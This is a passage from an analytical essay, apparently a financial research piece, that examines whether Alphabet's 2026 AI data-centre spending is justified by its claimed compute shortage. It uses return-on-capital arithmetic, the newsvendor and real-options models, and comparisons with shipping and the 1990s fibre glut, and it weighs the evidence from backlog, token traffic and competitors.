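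Porat has warned against asking too soon whether an investment will pay. In a May interview with Fast Company, *The New Rules of AI* (2026), she described Alphabet as "compute constrained". She also said Google had learned that a company which tries too early to identify exactly where a return will come from may get a quick win but fail to build for the long term. The patience she asked for is reasonable in a research-heavy company and suits investments whose uses nobody can yet predict, but her October remark implied that the shortage was already an answer to the doubters.

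Li (李), in *AI价格战愈演愈烈，入场壁垒也在下降*, summarises a September report by Edison Lee's team at Jefferies, Wood's own bank. The team found that demand for compute was still growing, but worried about whether revenue and profit would grow fast enough to justify the capital, now that more companies were offering good models. In Li's account, growing demand does not guarantee an adequate return on all the money invested, a distinction Wood did not make in her remark.

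### The return on the next $100 billion

Shareholders deciding whether to support another $100 billion of spending need to know Alphabet's marginal return, which is the extra profit from its latest investment divided by the cost of that investment. Proof that the company earns an excellent average return today, measured as total profit divided by all the capital invested, would not be enough, because the average can be high while the marginal return is low.

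Suppose a company earns 40% a year on $100 billion of capital, then invests another $60 billion that earns nothing. Its average return falls to 25%, which still looks very good. These numbers are invented but close to Alphabet's. New Constructs, an investment research firm, puts the company's return on invested capital at 40% in 2025, down from 53% in 2021. In August 2026, beelicapital's *Big Tech Incremental ROIC Analysis* estimated that the company's invested capital had grown by about 60% in twelve months. beelicapital still expected Google to keep earning strong returns, but to become more exposed to a fall in demand for AI.

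New capacity can also reduce the profits on old capacity. For example, a company might own ten data centres like the one in the table, which together cost $100 billion and earn $13 billion a year. If it spends another $100 billion on ten more and the extra supply pushes the price down by 20%, each data centre earns $0.6 billion a year even with all twenty full, and the total falls to $12 billion. The average return is 6%, but the marginal return on the second $100 billion is negative because yearly profit has fallen by $1 billion.

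Building may still be right if competitors would have added the same capacity anyway. The price would then have fallen by 20% regardless, and the original ten centres would have earned only $6 billion. Compared with that, the new centres bring in an extra $6 billion, a return of 6%. Porat made a similar point about Alphabet in May, saying that missing the shift to AI "would really be the error that we cannot make". Research Affiliates accept that heavy spending can be rational for each hyperscaler, since falling behind might cost more than overspending, but they warn that the same behaviour can destroy returns across the industry.

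The return on new investment is hard to measure during construction. Wells Fargo calculated that hyperscalers' return on newly invested capital had fallen from exceptional to about that of the average company in the S&P 500, according to iTiger's *4 charts show why massive AI spending has started to weigh* (February 2026). Such a figure can understate the return because it includes spending on data centres that have not opened and so earn no revenue.

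Current profits can be misleading in the other direction, because depreciation lags behind spending. Rijo reports that Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter of 2026, less than a sixth of the $51.4 billion it spent on capex. If that quarter's capex had the same mix of servers and buildings as the imaginary data centre, it would eventually add about $1.5 billion to depreciation every quarter.

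High profit margins don't show that the investment will pay either. Nowak put Google Cloud's incremental operating margin at 55%, meaning that 55 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became operating profit. That impressive margin doesn't measure how much capital the added revenue required. At 55%, the return is about 18% if an extra dollar of yearly revenue takes $3 of investment, and about 9% if it takes $6.

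A real shortage gives Alphabet good reason to expect that customers will fill the capacity it opens soon, and some freedom to raise prices until then. But a chip has to earn back its cost over several years, so the return also depends on how long prices hold, whether customers can keep paying, and how much profit each new round of spending adds. Alphabet can't infer any of these from the amount of unmet demand.

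## Is it too late to build once the demand has arrived?

Porat's argument about timing is in tension with her argument about the shortage. She told the summit that a company that waits for the need to appear has waited too long, so Alphabet can't hold off until it knows how long prices will last. But a data centre that Alphabet starts planning now may not open until 2029 or later, and the 2026 shortage is evidence about demand in 2026. Longer construction times strengthen the case for ordering early, but they also make today's shortage weaker evidence that the new capacity will sell.

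### How long each part takes

On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Pichai said that time horizons in the supply chain were lengthening. He added that how far the company could close the gap with demand in 2026 depended on what it had done in earlier years.

Getting electric power usually takes longest. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the stages of connecting a data centre to the grid. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of different ways to power one. The table combines their figures with estimates from *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

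| What a developer or supplier needs | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | 18 to 36 months | Song and colleagues |
| Grid planning and construction | 5 to 10 years | Song and colleagues |
| Whole project, from planning to connection | 2.5 years in Dallas, 5 in Atlanta, 7 in Virginia | Song and colleagues |
| Large power transformer | Up to 4 years, about double the wait in 2021 | *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* |
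| Gas turbine for a power plant | 4 to 7 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| New chip factory | 3 to 5 years | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

A developer in Virginia who applied for power and began building on the same day could have a finished data centre years before the electricity arrived. Song and colleagues report that some data centres are complete but unconnected. In January 2026 Marsden Hanna, who leads Google's climate policy, said that one utility had told the company that just studying a connection would take 12 years, according to Techzine.

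That is an extreme case, and developers can get around the queue by building in Texas or generating their own power. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a developer who orders equipment carefully could open a first off-grid plant in about 24 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that energy will not limit the growth of the largest AI training runs before the end of the decade.

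Chips are quicker to obtain while factories have spare capacity, because an existing plant can fill an order within months. Once every plant is full, more supply has to wait for a new one. The same is true of memory chips. Intel said in its third-quarter results that it could not fill every order because memory, packaging substrates (the layers that connect a chip to its circuit board) and other components were too scarce, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

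### What Alphabet can put off

Alphabet plans to put about 60% of its 2026 capex into servers and 40% into data centres and network equipment, according to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026). On a total of roughly $200 billion, that is about $120 billion for servers and $80 billion for data centres and network equipment.

Land, buildings and grid connections take the longest to secure, but they will still be useful in ten years. A company that obtains them two years too soon loses mainly the return it could have earned on the money elsewhere. A server bought two years too soon has used up much of its life by the time it is needed, and the company could have bought a better one by waiting. A sensible company therefore starts building sites early and buys servers later. The argument that it will be too late to build once demand arrives is fair for power and land, but much less convincing for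 most of the $120 billion.

But delaying server purchases is cheap only until Alphabet has signed for them, and in a shortage suppliers want early commitments. Alphabet's report for the September quarter lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and another $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet started, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The purchase commitments include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and some of the payments fall after 2031, but they total more than four times this year's capex. Alphabet has therefore already lost some of the flexibility it would have if demand weakened.

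Spending can change a little within a year. In the March conversation that Alphabet published, Ashkenazi said the company had forecast about $75 billion of capex for 2025 and ended the year at $91 billion. Faster construction or early chip deliveries can bring spending forward, and delays can push it back. She also said there was a limit to what a company could add in the same year.

### What the turn to "AI first" cost

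Lake reports that Porat described the current capital spending as a payoff from Google's 2016 turn to "AI first". The turn is a good precedent for long-term research. Google had begun using its own AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), in 2015, and by 2026 it could train its Gemini models on the seventh generation. A rival that started designing chips when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would have been years behind.

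Porat's example is a weaker precedent for spending $200 billion in a year. Alphabet's entire capex in 2016 was about $10 billion, most of which would have been useful for search and video whatever happened to AI. Google spent a modest sum on research and chip design, which gave it the chance to spend heavily later, once it knew that AI worked. If the early work had failed, the loss would have been tiny for Alphabet. Porat also chose the example after it had succeeded. Google prepared early for a boom in video games streamed from data centres too, but it closed its streaming service, Stadia, in January 2023.

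### How much to build when demand is uncertain

The newsvendor model is operations researchers' standard rule for orders of this kind. A newspaper seller must decide each morning how many copies to buy. Running out loses sales, but unsold copies are worthless. If Cu is the profit lost on each copy the seller is short and Co is the loss on each unsold copy, the seller should buy enough to cover demand with probability Cu ÷ (Cu + Co).

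The rule follows from asking whether one more copy is worth buying. If the order already covers demand with probability *p*, the extra copy has a 1 − *p* chance of selling and earning Cu, and a *p* chance of going unsold and losing Co. It is worth buying as long as the expected gain, (1 − *p*) × Cu, exceeds the expected loss, *p* × Co. The two are equal when *p* = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co).

If Cu is 3 and Co is 1, the answer is 3 ÷ 4, so the company should build up to the 75th percentile of demand. Suppose it believes demand in three years is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 megawatts (the industry measures data centres by the power they draw). The 75th percentile is then 175 megawatts.

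| Capacity built, megawatts | Average shortfall | Average surplus | Average cost (3 × shortfall + 1 × surplus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| 175 | 3.1 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Here a company should build for more than average demand, but not for the highest demand imaginable. If it follows the rule, it will have spare machines three times out of four. When shortages are expensive, good planning therefore leaves some capacity idle, and critics are wrong to treat every idle machine as proof of a bubble.

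Pichai gave the same reasoning on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". In the model's terms, he was saying that Cu is much larger than Co. Porat was on the call, her last as chief financial officer.

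Sandler's worry about 2025 turned out to be premature, and Ashkenazi has since reported that Cloud ended several quarters in a row with more demand than it could supply. Under the rule, a company for which shortages are so expensive should seldom be short. Repeated shortages suggest that Alphabet's forecasts were too low or that it couldn't get everything it wanted, and Ashkenazi said in March that demand had exceeded expectations. So with hindsight, Alphabet should have built more in 2024. But its capex roughly quadrupled from about $13 billion a quarter when Pichai spoke to $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it could now be spending too much even though it spent too little then.

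### Alphabet's costs of being wrong

Two pieces of evidence support a high Cu. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. Newkirk and colleagues estimate what delay costs across the industry by adding the value of the computing lost during construction to the price of energy. Solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network are rarely the cheapest power source by the usual measure. Once the lost computing counts, they become the cheapest modelled option in 85% of US locations, because developers can install them quickly. (The figure falls to 55% if gas plants become available sooner.)

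That result depends on the model's assumed value for an hour of chip time. If chip rents fall, speed is worth less. Alphabet can also reduce Cu by renting capacity from other companies, as it already does. Having built too little then costs it only the extra rent, which is less than the whole profit on the sale. Renting requires another company to have spare machines, so it offers little protection when every cloud company is short at once.

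A low Co is easier to defend for Alphabet than for a company that only rents out chips, because Search, YouTube and AI research can all use spare machines. Pichai said in 2024 that surplus infrastructure would be widely useful across the company and had a long useful life. If demand is growing, a surplus also lasts only until demand catches up. Alphabet then loses a year of depreciation and the cost of the capital on a machine that arrives a year early, rather than its whole price.

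But Alphabet could put spare machines to use and still lose money on them. A researcher will always find something to do with another thousand chips, but the results may be worth less than the chips cost. The other uses may also shrink when outside demand does. If customers lose interest in AI, Alphabet will have less reason to train larger models, and the second-hand price of chips will fall too. Pichai's estimate of a small Co is therefore much more plausible if only Alphabet has a surplus than if the whole industry does.

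The rule also makes the disagreement with Wood more precise. Suppose cheap Chinese models reduce the profit on each unit, so that Cu falls from 3 to 1. The best level drops from 175 megawatts to 150, even though demand hasn't changed. If spare machines then become harder to reuse and Co rises to 3, the best level drops to 125. A planner who sees a shortage may raise the demand forecast above the range of 100 to 200 megawatts, but the shortage doesn't establish Cu and Co, which determine how much of the range to build for.

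### The case for waiting

Unlike the newsvendor, who has to decide before the day begins, a company can often wait. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a theory of what waiting is worth in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that makes an irreversible investment gives up the option of keeping its money in response to later news. They conclude that building is justified only if the expected profit exceeds the value of keeping that option.

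The imaginary data centre, with its $4 billion building and $6 billion of servers, shows how this works. Suppose its future cash, in today's money, will be worth $19 billion if demand is strong and $3 billion if demand is weak, and the two are equally likely. The company will learn which it is in a year or two. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

| Gain or loss, $ billion | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average |
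|---|---|---|---|
| Build and equip the centre now | +9 | −7 | +1.0 |
| Put up the building now, buy servers once demand is known | +9 | −4 | +2.5 |
| Wait for both, at a cost of $2 billion in lost business | +7 | 0 | +3.5 |
| Wait for both, at a cost of $6 billion in lost business | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |

Building everything at once is the worst of the four choices, even though it makes money on average and so would pass a simple test of expected profit. Waiting is best if it costs little, because the company avoids the bad outcome entirely.

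The standard reply is that rivals won't wait. A customer lost to Microsoft may stay there for years, which would raise the lost business in the example from $2 billion to $6 billion. Once waiting costs more than $4 billion, the best choice changes from waiting to starting the building and postponing the servers. Buying everything immediately is still the worst choice, so competition can justify starting a site early without justifying ordering all its equipment early.

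Postponing server purchases is riskier than the table suggests, because other companies may buy the servers first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that large AI companies can keep growing in the near term by taking big shares of the available chips. One company's early order lengthens the wait for the others, which gives them a reason to order even earlier.

Steven Grenadier showed in *The Strategic Exercise of Options* (1996) that this kind of race can produce too many buildings even when nobody is being foolish. In his model of property development, each developer wants to wait but fears that a competitor will build first. That fear can set off a burst of construction even while demand and property values are falling.

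### How a shortage becomes a glut

Economists have known the mechanism since the 1930s, when they used it to explain why the price of pigs rose and fell every few years. When prices are high, many farmers breed more pigs. The pigs reach the market at the same time, the price collapses, farmers cut back, and the next shortage begins. This is called the cobweb model because the path of prices and quantities looks like a cobweb on a graph of supply and demand. The swings shrink if buyers respond to prices more strongly than producers do, and grow if producers respond more strongly.

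Cloud companies could fall into the same pattern. Suppose customers want 100 units of computing and the industry can supply 80. Four companies each order 10 more units, expecting to win half of the missing business. Each order looks cautious. Three years later the industry has 120 units, and unless demand has grown by a fifth by then, somebody has to cut prices. If capacity took only a month to arrive, the later companies would have seen the gap closing and cancelled their orders. Because it takes years, each company finds out what the others ordered too late to change its own plans.

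Shipping is the best-documented modern case. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied the market for dry-bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as coal and grain, from 1976 to 2011. When ships earned a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, and the returns that followed were low. Greenwood and Hanson's explanation is that owners expected strong demand to last longer than it did and paid too little attention to how many ships their competitors were ordering. The second error could ruin even an owner who forecast demand correctly.

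The Baltic Dry Index, which tracks the cost of hiring dry bulk ships, fell from 11,793 in May 2008 to 663 in December. The financial crisis caused the collapse, but ships ordered during the boom kept arriving for years, which made the recovery harder.

Data-centre developers are planning on the same scale at the same time. Song and colleagues list 11,300 megawatts of operating capacity in Virginia and 37,500 planned. Atlanta and Dallas each have 1,800 megawatts operating and 10,000 planned. Much of the planned capacity will never be built. Grid operators used to serve applicants in order of arrival, so developers applied early to hold a place, and some applications were speculative. Operators in several regions now prioritise the projects that are most ready. Long queues for power are poor evidence of future demand, since several applications may be for the same customer's need.

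The queues also make a sudden glut less likely. If every project in Virginia has to wait for transformers and power lines, they can't all open in the same year. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that technology companies are famous for moving fast while utilities move very slowly. The delays frustrate Google, but they give the industry more time to notice that it has ordered too much. They can also leave companies with finished buildings, or servers they have already paid for, waiting for electricity, so that they lose money on idle capital while still short of usable capacity.

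### Fibre, 1996 to 2002

America's telecoms boom began with real growth and ended in heavy losses. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the market to more competition, and old and new carriers raced to lay fibre-optic cable between the same cities. The Wall Street Journal reported that by June 2001, 39 million miles of fibre lay beneath the United States, and the bank Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 3% of its capacity was in use. In July 2002 Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that the industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value and nearly 500,000 jobs in two years. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, had gone bankrupt that month with $107 billion of assets on its books.

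The 3% figure makes the waste look worse than it was. A fibre mile is one mile of a single glass strand, and a cable can hold hundreds of strands. Most of the cost is in digging the trench and getting permission to dig it. An extra strand costs very little once the trench is open, so Co is tiny and, under the newsvendor rule, carriers should lay far more strands than anyone needs at first. The expensive mistake was digging so many trenches along the same routes. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, which multiplied its capacity, so carriers needed fewer strands.

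Carriers justified the digging by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, spent years investigating this claim. He and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic had grown at about that rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, then slowed to doubling roughly once a year. Odlyzko traced the myth largely to WorldCom and its internet subsidiary, UUNET. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in a 1998 report.

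Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and about 25,000-fold in four years, compared with 16-fold in four years for traffic that doubles once a year. A carrier that built for the faster rate and got the slower one would, after four years, have had more than a thousand times the capacity it needed. No carrier built on that scale, but the claim of 100-day doubling made almost any plan seem modest. The claim was also hard to check, because a carrier could measure only its own network. A carrier whose traffic only doubled in a year could conclude that it was losing customers to faster-growing rivals, and build more.

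AI companies have better information about demand than telecom carriers had in 1998. Cloud providers publish their revenue every quarter, and customers have to pay for what they use, so demand for AI is much harder to exaggerate than internet traffic was. The machines are also in use, whereas a carrier could leave buried fibre unused for years.

Data-centre owners also have an advantage over carriers because they can postpone the larger part of their spending. Carriers put most of their money into trenches at the start and could postpone only the cheaper equipment that sends light through the fibre.

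The short life of chips is bad for whoever owns the surplus, but it also shortens a glut. If companies stopped buying, much of the surplus would age out within several years, and prices could recover sooner than they did for fibre.

Despite these differences, Alphabet still has to forecast demand. EconoTimes reports that Google Cloud's revenue was 103% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Internet traffic was actually growing about that fast when the carriers went bankrupt. Demand that doubles every year can support a lot of construction, but the carriers lost their money because they had built for even faster growth.

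## Is Alphabet really short of computing capacity?

The telecoms carriers overbuilt partly because they trusted a growth rate that no single company could check. Alphabet's shortage is similarly hard for outsiders to check, because the company doesn't disclose how much business it turns away. They have to infer the size of the shortage, and whether unserved customers would pay a profitable price, from executives' statements, the contracts customers sign, the computing they use, and what Alphabet does when it runs out of machines.

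### What executives told investors

Alphabet's executives described a shortage on four consecutive earnings calls. On the *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Ashkenazi said the company had more demand than supply. She expected supply to stay tight in 2026, even though Alphabet was deploying servers and building data centres faster than before. In Alphabet's transcript of the February 2026 call, Pichai predicted that the company would be short of supply all year. When an analyst asked what kept the executives up at night, Pichai named computing capacity and listed power, land and the supply chain as constraints.

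In April Pichai called the company "compute constrained in the near term", according to Alphabet's transcript. In July, on the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, he described being supply constrained as "a sign of momentum and rapid adoption" (Pichai, 2026).

On the October 2026 call, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, spoke of "extraordinary demand" for systems built on Google's own chips (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). That is a weaker claim than saying capacity is short, because a company with plenty of machines could also report extraordinary demand. But Porat had called Alphabet capacity constrained only two weeks earlier.

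All these people have an interest in the answer. Executives would rather blame missed sales on a lack of machines than on a lack of customers, and a shortage helps them justify the spending. Their statements still carry some weight. American securities law protects companies' forecasts if they come with suitable warnings, but it doesn't protect false statements about a quarter that has already ended. Pichai said in April, without giving a figure, that Cloud would have earned more in the quarter just ended if it could have met demand. Inventing that claim would have been riskier than making an optimistic forecast.

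### What the backlog measures

Alphabet also publishes two series of figures that bear on demand: Google Cloud's backlog, and the number of tokens that Google's models process each minute through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let customers' software use a model directly. The third-quarter 2026 figures come from 王 (2026), *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*, and the earlier ones from Alphabet's calls.

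| Quarter | Cloud backlog, $ billion | Increase in the quarter, $ billion | API tokens per minute, billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 155 | 49 | 7 |
| Q4 2025 | 240 | 85 | over 10 |
| Q1 2026 | 462 | 222 | over 16 |
| Q2 2026 | 514 | 52 | about 22 |
| Q3 2026 | 561 | 47 | nearly 32 |

The backlog more than tripled in a year, but over half of the increase came in the first quarter of 2026, when Alphabet began to include sales of TPU hardware that customers will install in their own data centres. Those customers need Google's chips but not space in its data centres. Ashkenazi said that ordinary cloud contracts still made up most of the backlog, but did not give the hardware's share.

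The increase has since slowed to about $50 billion a quarter. Demand may be growing less quickly, or Alphabet may have less capacity left to promise. The backlog figures are consistent with both explanations, which have opposite implications for Porat's argument.

A contract can be in the backlog without the customer waiting for capacity. A company that signs in 2026 for machines it wants in 2028 adds to the backlog at once, but it isn't waiting for anything yet. Longer contracts also enlarge the backlog, since a customer who signs for ten years instead of five adds twice as much to it but uses the same number of machines. If customers sign longer contracts because they are worried about a shortage, the backlog will grow faster than their need for computing.

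The backlog is better evidence about the near future. 王 reports that Alphabet expects more than half of the $561 billion to become revenue within 24 months. Contracts already signed would therefore bring in at least $280 billion, or an average of $35 billion a quarter, compared with the $30.7 billion that all of Google Cloud took in during the third quarter. Some of the contract revenue will come from hardware sales, but Alphabet probably can't deliver the rest with the data centres it has today.

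Some of the promised revenue comes from a buyer with ties to Alphabet. Alphabet's total backlog, including a small amount outside Cloud, was $567.7 billion at the end of September. Rijo reports that $16.8 billion of it was a contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Crux offers TPU systems to its own customers, so it placed the order partly to meet demand it still has to find.

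Customers' usage comes closer to measuring present demand. Alphabet said in February that existing Cloud customers were exceeding their initial commitments by more than 30%. The figure rose to 45% in April and more than 50% in July. These customers want more computing than they signed up for, and they are getting at least some of it, so Google still has some capacity to sell.

### What the token counts measure

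API traffic grew more than fourfold in the year to October 2026. Google's models now process 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers and companies, or about 1,400 trillion a month. That is more than the 1,300 trillion a month that Alphabet says it was processing across all its products in October 2025, when the API accounted for less than a quarter of the total.

Google may not need many more machines to handle this growth, because the cost of producing a token has also been falling. Gemini's serving cost fell 78% during 2025. If that fall came entirely from getting more tokens out of each machine, and the improvement continued at the same rate, Google could have served this year's API traffic, which is 4.6 times last year's, with about the same number of machines (4.6 × 0.22 ≈ 1.01).

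The need for machines has probably grown. Part of the cost reduction may have come from cheaper hardware, and customers now use AI agents that run larger models for hours on a single task. But a small model needs far less computing per token than a large one, and Pichai said in July that demand was especially strong for Gemini Flash, the cheaper and more efficient series. The token count alone doesn't show how much of the growth needed new capacity.

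Token traffic doesn't measure revenue either. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has an introductory price of $2 per million tokens a customer sends (input) and $10 per million the model produces (output), according to 王. Input stored from an earlier request costs 5% of the normal input price. At those rates, a year of traffic at the October level would bring in about $1.7 billion if it were all stored input and about $168 billion if it were all output. The real mix is between the two, and much of the traffic runs on cheaper models.

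### When Alphabet pays for the shortage

Actions that cost Alphabet money are better evidence than its executives' descriptions of demand. In June 2026, news reports said that Google had limited how much of its AI capacity Meta could use. Meta is one of the world's largest buyers of computing and can certainly pay, so if Google had suitable machines standing idle, it would lose revenue by refusing to rent them to Meta. This evidence is weaker because Meta competes with Google in advertising and AI, which gave Google a reason to serve other customers first.

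Alphabet has also rented computing capacity from outside firms, including SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its data centres since February 2026. Alphabet expects such leases to reduce Cloud's profit margins, a cost that a company with enough machines of its own would have no reason to accept. (Alphabet owns part of SpaceX, so the two companies may have had other reasons to do business, but the lower margins are still a real cost.)

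Capex costs Alphabet far more, but it can't count as evidence of a shortage, because the shortage is the reason Porat gives for the spending.

Some of Alphabet's other actions are harder to reconcile with a severe shortage. It has been winning new cloud customers at more than twice the rate of a year before, and it launched Carbon at an introductory discount. In April, on the same call where Pichai said Cloud had missed revenue for lack of capacity, Ashkenazi said the company was investing in marketing for its AI products. In February, Pichai's colleague Philipp Schindler described a partnership with Reliance Jio, an Indian telecoms company, to offer more than 500 million consumers an 18-month free trial of Gemini.

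Alphabet uses some of its scarce computing capacity to serve hundreds of millions of people who use Gemini for free, while it turns away businesses that would pay. It wants people to adopt Gemini before they settle on a competitor's product, and it hopes to earn money from them later through subscriptions and advertising. That may be a good decision, even though it reduces profit this quarter. The Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in October 2025 to a billion a year later. In April 2026 it still had no advertisements, so subscriptions were its main direct source of revenue. Free users' demand for computing is real, but it doesn't show what anyone would pay for it.

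The discount on Carbon similarly lengthens the queue of paying customers, because some of them would leave if Google charged more.

### How Alphabet divides its machines

In April, the analyst Michael Nathanson asked Pichai how he chose between internal projects and outside customers. Pichai said that planning starts with the computing that Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, needs to develop leading models. He called this "a core principle", because everything else Google does with AI depends on those models. The company then makes long-range plans for Google Cloud and for Search, YouTube and its other main businesses, and considers demand for TPU hardware that customers want to install themselves.

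Cloud customers are therefore competing for computing with Alphabet's research programme, which the company puts first. Suppose Alphabet has 100 units of computing and gives 28 to research, 20 to its own products and 52 to Cloud. (Ashkenazi put Cloud's share for 2026 at just over half, but the other figures are invented.) If cloud customers would buy 60 units at current prices, Cloud is 8 units short. Alphabet could end that shortage by cutting research to 20 units. It chooses not to because it thinks the last 8 units of research are worth more than the revenue from renting them out.

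This makes the shortage partly a choice, though Alphabet is still short of capacity to sell. If the research is as valuable as Alphabet thinks, the company has good uses for more than 100 units and is right to build more. But nobody outside the company pays for the research directly, so the size of the shortage depends on management's own estimate of what the research is worth. A sceptic who thinks Alphabet trains too many large models will conclude that it already has enough machines for its customers.

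Selling TPUs raises a similar problem. On the April call, Nowak asked how Google would price chips for outside buyers when using them in its own cloud earned such a high return. Pichai answered that some customers, such as trading firms, want the machines on their own premises, and that selling more chips gives Google economies of scale. Alphabet expected a small part of the revenue from these sales in 2026 and most of it in 2027. By October, Kurian was calling TPU systems a meaningful contributor to Cloud's growth. Haranas reports that Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers and has agreements to offer the systems through Oracle and Crux AI.

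Alphabet seems to be selling its TPU chips even though it is short of computing capacity. Whether this makes the shortage worse depends on what Alphabet lacks. If it has chips but not enough buildings with electricity, a customer who supplies the building lets Google earn money from chips it couldn't otherwise switch on. If it lacks chips, every TPU it sells is one that its own cloud can't rent out. The constraints Pichai listed in February included power, land and the supply chain, so the answer may differ from one site to another. In either case, the sales show that Alphabet doesn't think it must keep every chip for its own data centres.

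### Evidence from outside the company

Alphabet's largest competitors have reported shortages too. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in October 2025 that she expected the company to be short of capacity until at least June 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the same week that Amazon was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it.

These executives have the same motive as Pichai to justify their spending, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But their companies compete with Google for many of the same customers. If Microsoft or Amazon had plenty of suitable machines, customers Google turned away could go there, and Google's queue would shrink. 王 puts revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, at about $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 48% from a year earlier. Google's cloud was growing at the same time, so customers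 moving from one company to the other can't explain the growth of both.

Hood also gave a rare indication of how much a shortage slows growth. In January 2026 she said that Azure, which had grown 39% in the latest quarter, would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the AI chips Microsoft had brought into service over the previous two quarters. Microsoft had used some of them for its own products and research. As at Alphabet, this was part of the reason it was short of machines for customers.

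Chip rental prices should be a better test than any executive's statement, because they depend on what many buyers will pay many sellers. The evidence is mixed. Research Affiliates found that rents for Nvidia's H100 had fallen by more than half by late 2025, when Ashkenazi was reporting more demand than supply. Such a fall would be surprising if every kind of AI chip had been scarce.

One explanation is that newer chips do more work per dollar, which lowers the value of older ones even when demand is high. Dozens of neoclouds also rent out the H100, and some have to accept low prices because they have debts to pay. A large customer that needs tens of thousands of new chips in one place, connected to the data it already keeps with Google, can't replace them with a few hundred H100s from several small firms. Google can therefore be short of what its customers want while other kinds of computing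 get cheaper.

In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving blocks of Nvidia chips for AI work by about 15%. Cloud companies have usually cut prices over time, so an increase on chips that customers already had access to is good evidence that the chips had become scarcer. It also shows that a hyperscaler can raise prices in a shortage, which Porat's argument depends on.

Shortages of memory chips and other components are weaker evidence that Alphabet is short of computing capacity than they seem. Microsoft's higher bill for memory and Intel's unfilled orders show that companies are trying to build many servers, but much of the demand for those components comes from the hyperscalers themselves. If the hyperscalers were all overestimating how much computing their customers will want, memory would be just as scarce until they discovered their mistake and cancelled their orders.

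Electricity shortages are better evidence of today's capacity, because a data centre without power can't serve anyone. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company's main problem was a lack of powered buildings, and that it could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. Such shortages limit what companies can sell now, whether or not they have ordered too much for later.

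Investors who sold Alphabet's shares after the October results had worries other than demand for Cloud. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that the fall wiped out more than $280 billion of market value within hours. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, thought Cloud had performed as needed and the trouble was everything else, including slower growth in Search. The analyst Luke Lango said the problem was "how do we pay for it", not a lack of demand. Neither can see Google's order book, but both had the chance to question Cloud's growth and didn't.

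### The size of the shortage

The evidence supports the first premise of Porat's argument, that Alphabet is short of capacity because demand is strong. In early 2026, at least, customers wanted to buy more from Google Cloud than it could deliver, at prices that left Cloud with a healthy operating profit. Pichai's statement about lost revenue, the outside capacity that Alphabet rented and the similar shortages at its competitors are hard to explain otherwise. Porat's statement in October is consistent with what the company had been telling investors for a year.

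But the premise is true of a shortage of almost any size, and the case for the spending depends on how large the shortage is. If Alphabet is turning away business worth 2% of Cloud's revenue, or about $0.6 billion a quarter, that business would not quite fill one of the imaginary data centres from earlier, each of which costs $10 billion and takes in $3 billion a year. If the figure were 30%, or about $9 billion a quarter, it would fill twelve of them, which would cost about $120 billion.

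Gerut reports that Alphabet's capital spending will reach about $300 billion in 2027. Even the larger of these hypothetical shortages would account for less than half of that. Alphabet has to justify the rest with contracts that start later, the needs of its own products and research, and customers it doesn't yet have.

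## Who has promised to pay for the capacity?

The value of a contract that starts in 2028 depends on whether the customer will pay, and two customers signed a very large share of the cloud companies' contracts. 龙 reports that Wood counted a combined backlog of $2.34 trillion at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at the end of June 2026, up 186% in a year. By his count, OpenAI and Anthropic owed about half of it.

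### From a signature to a payment

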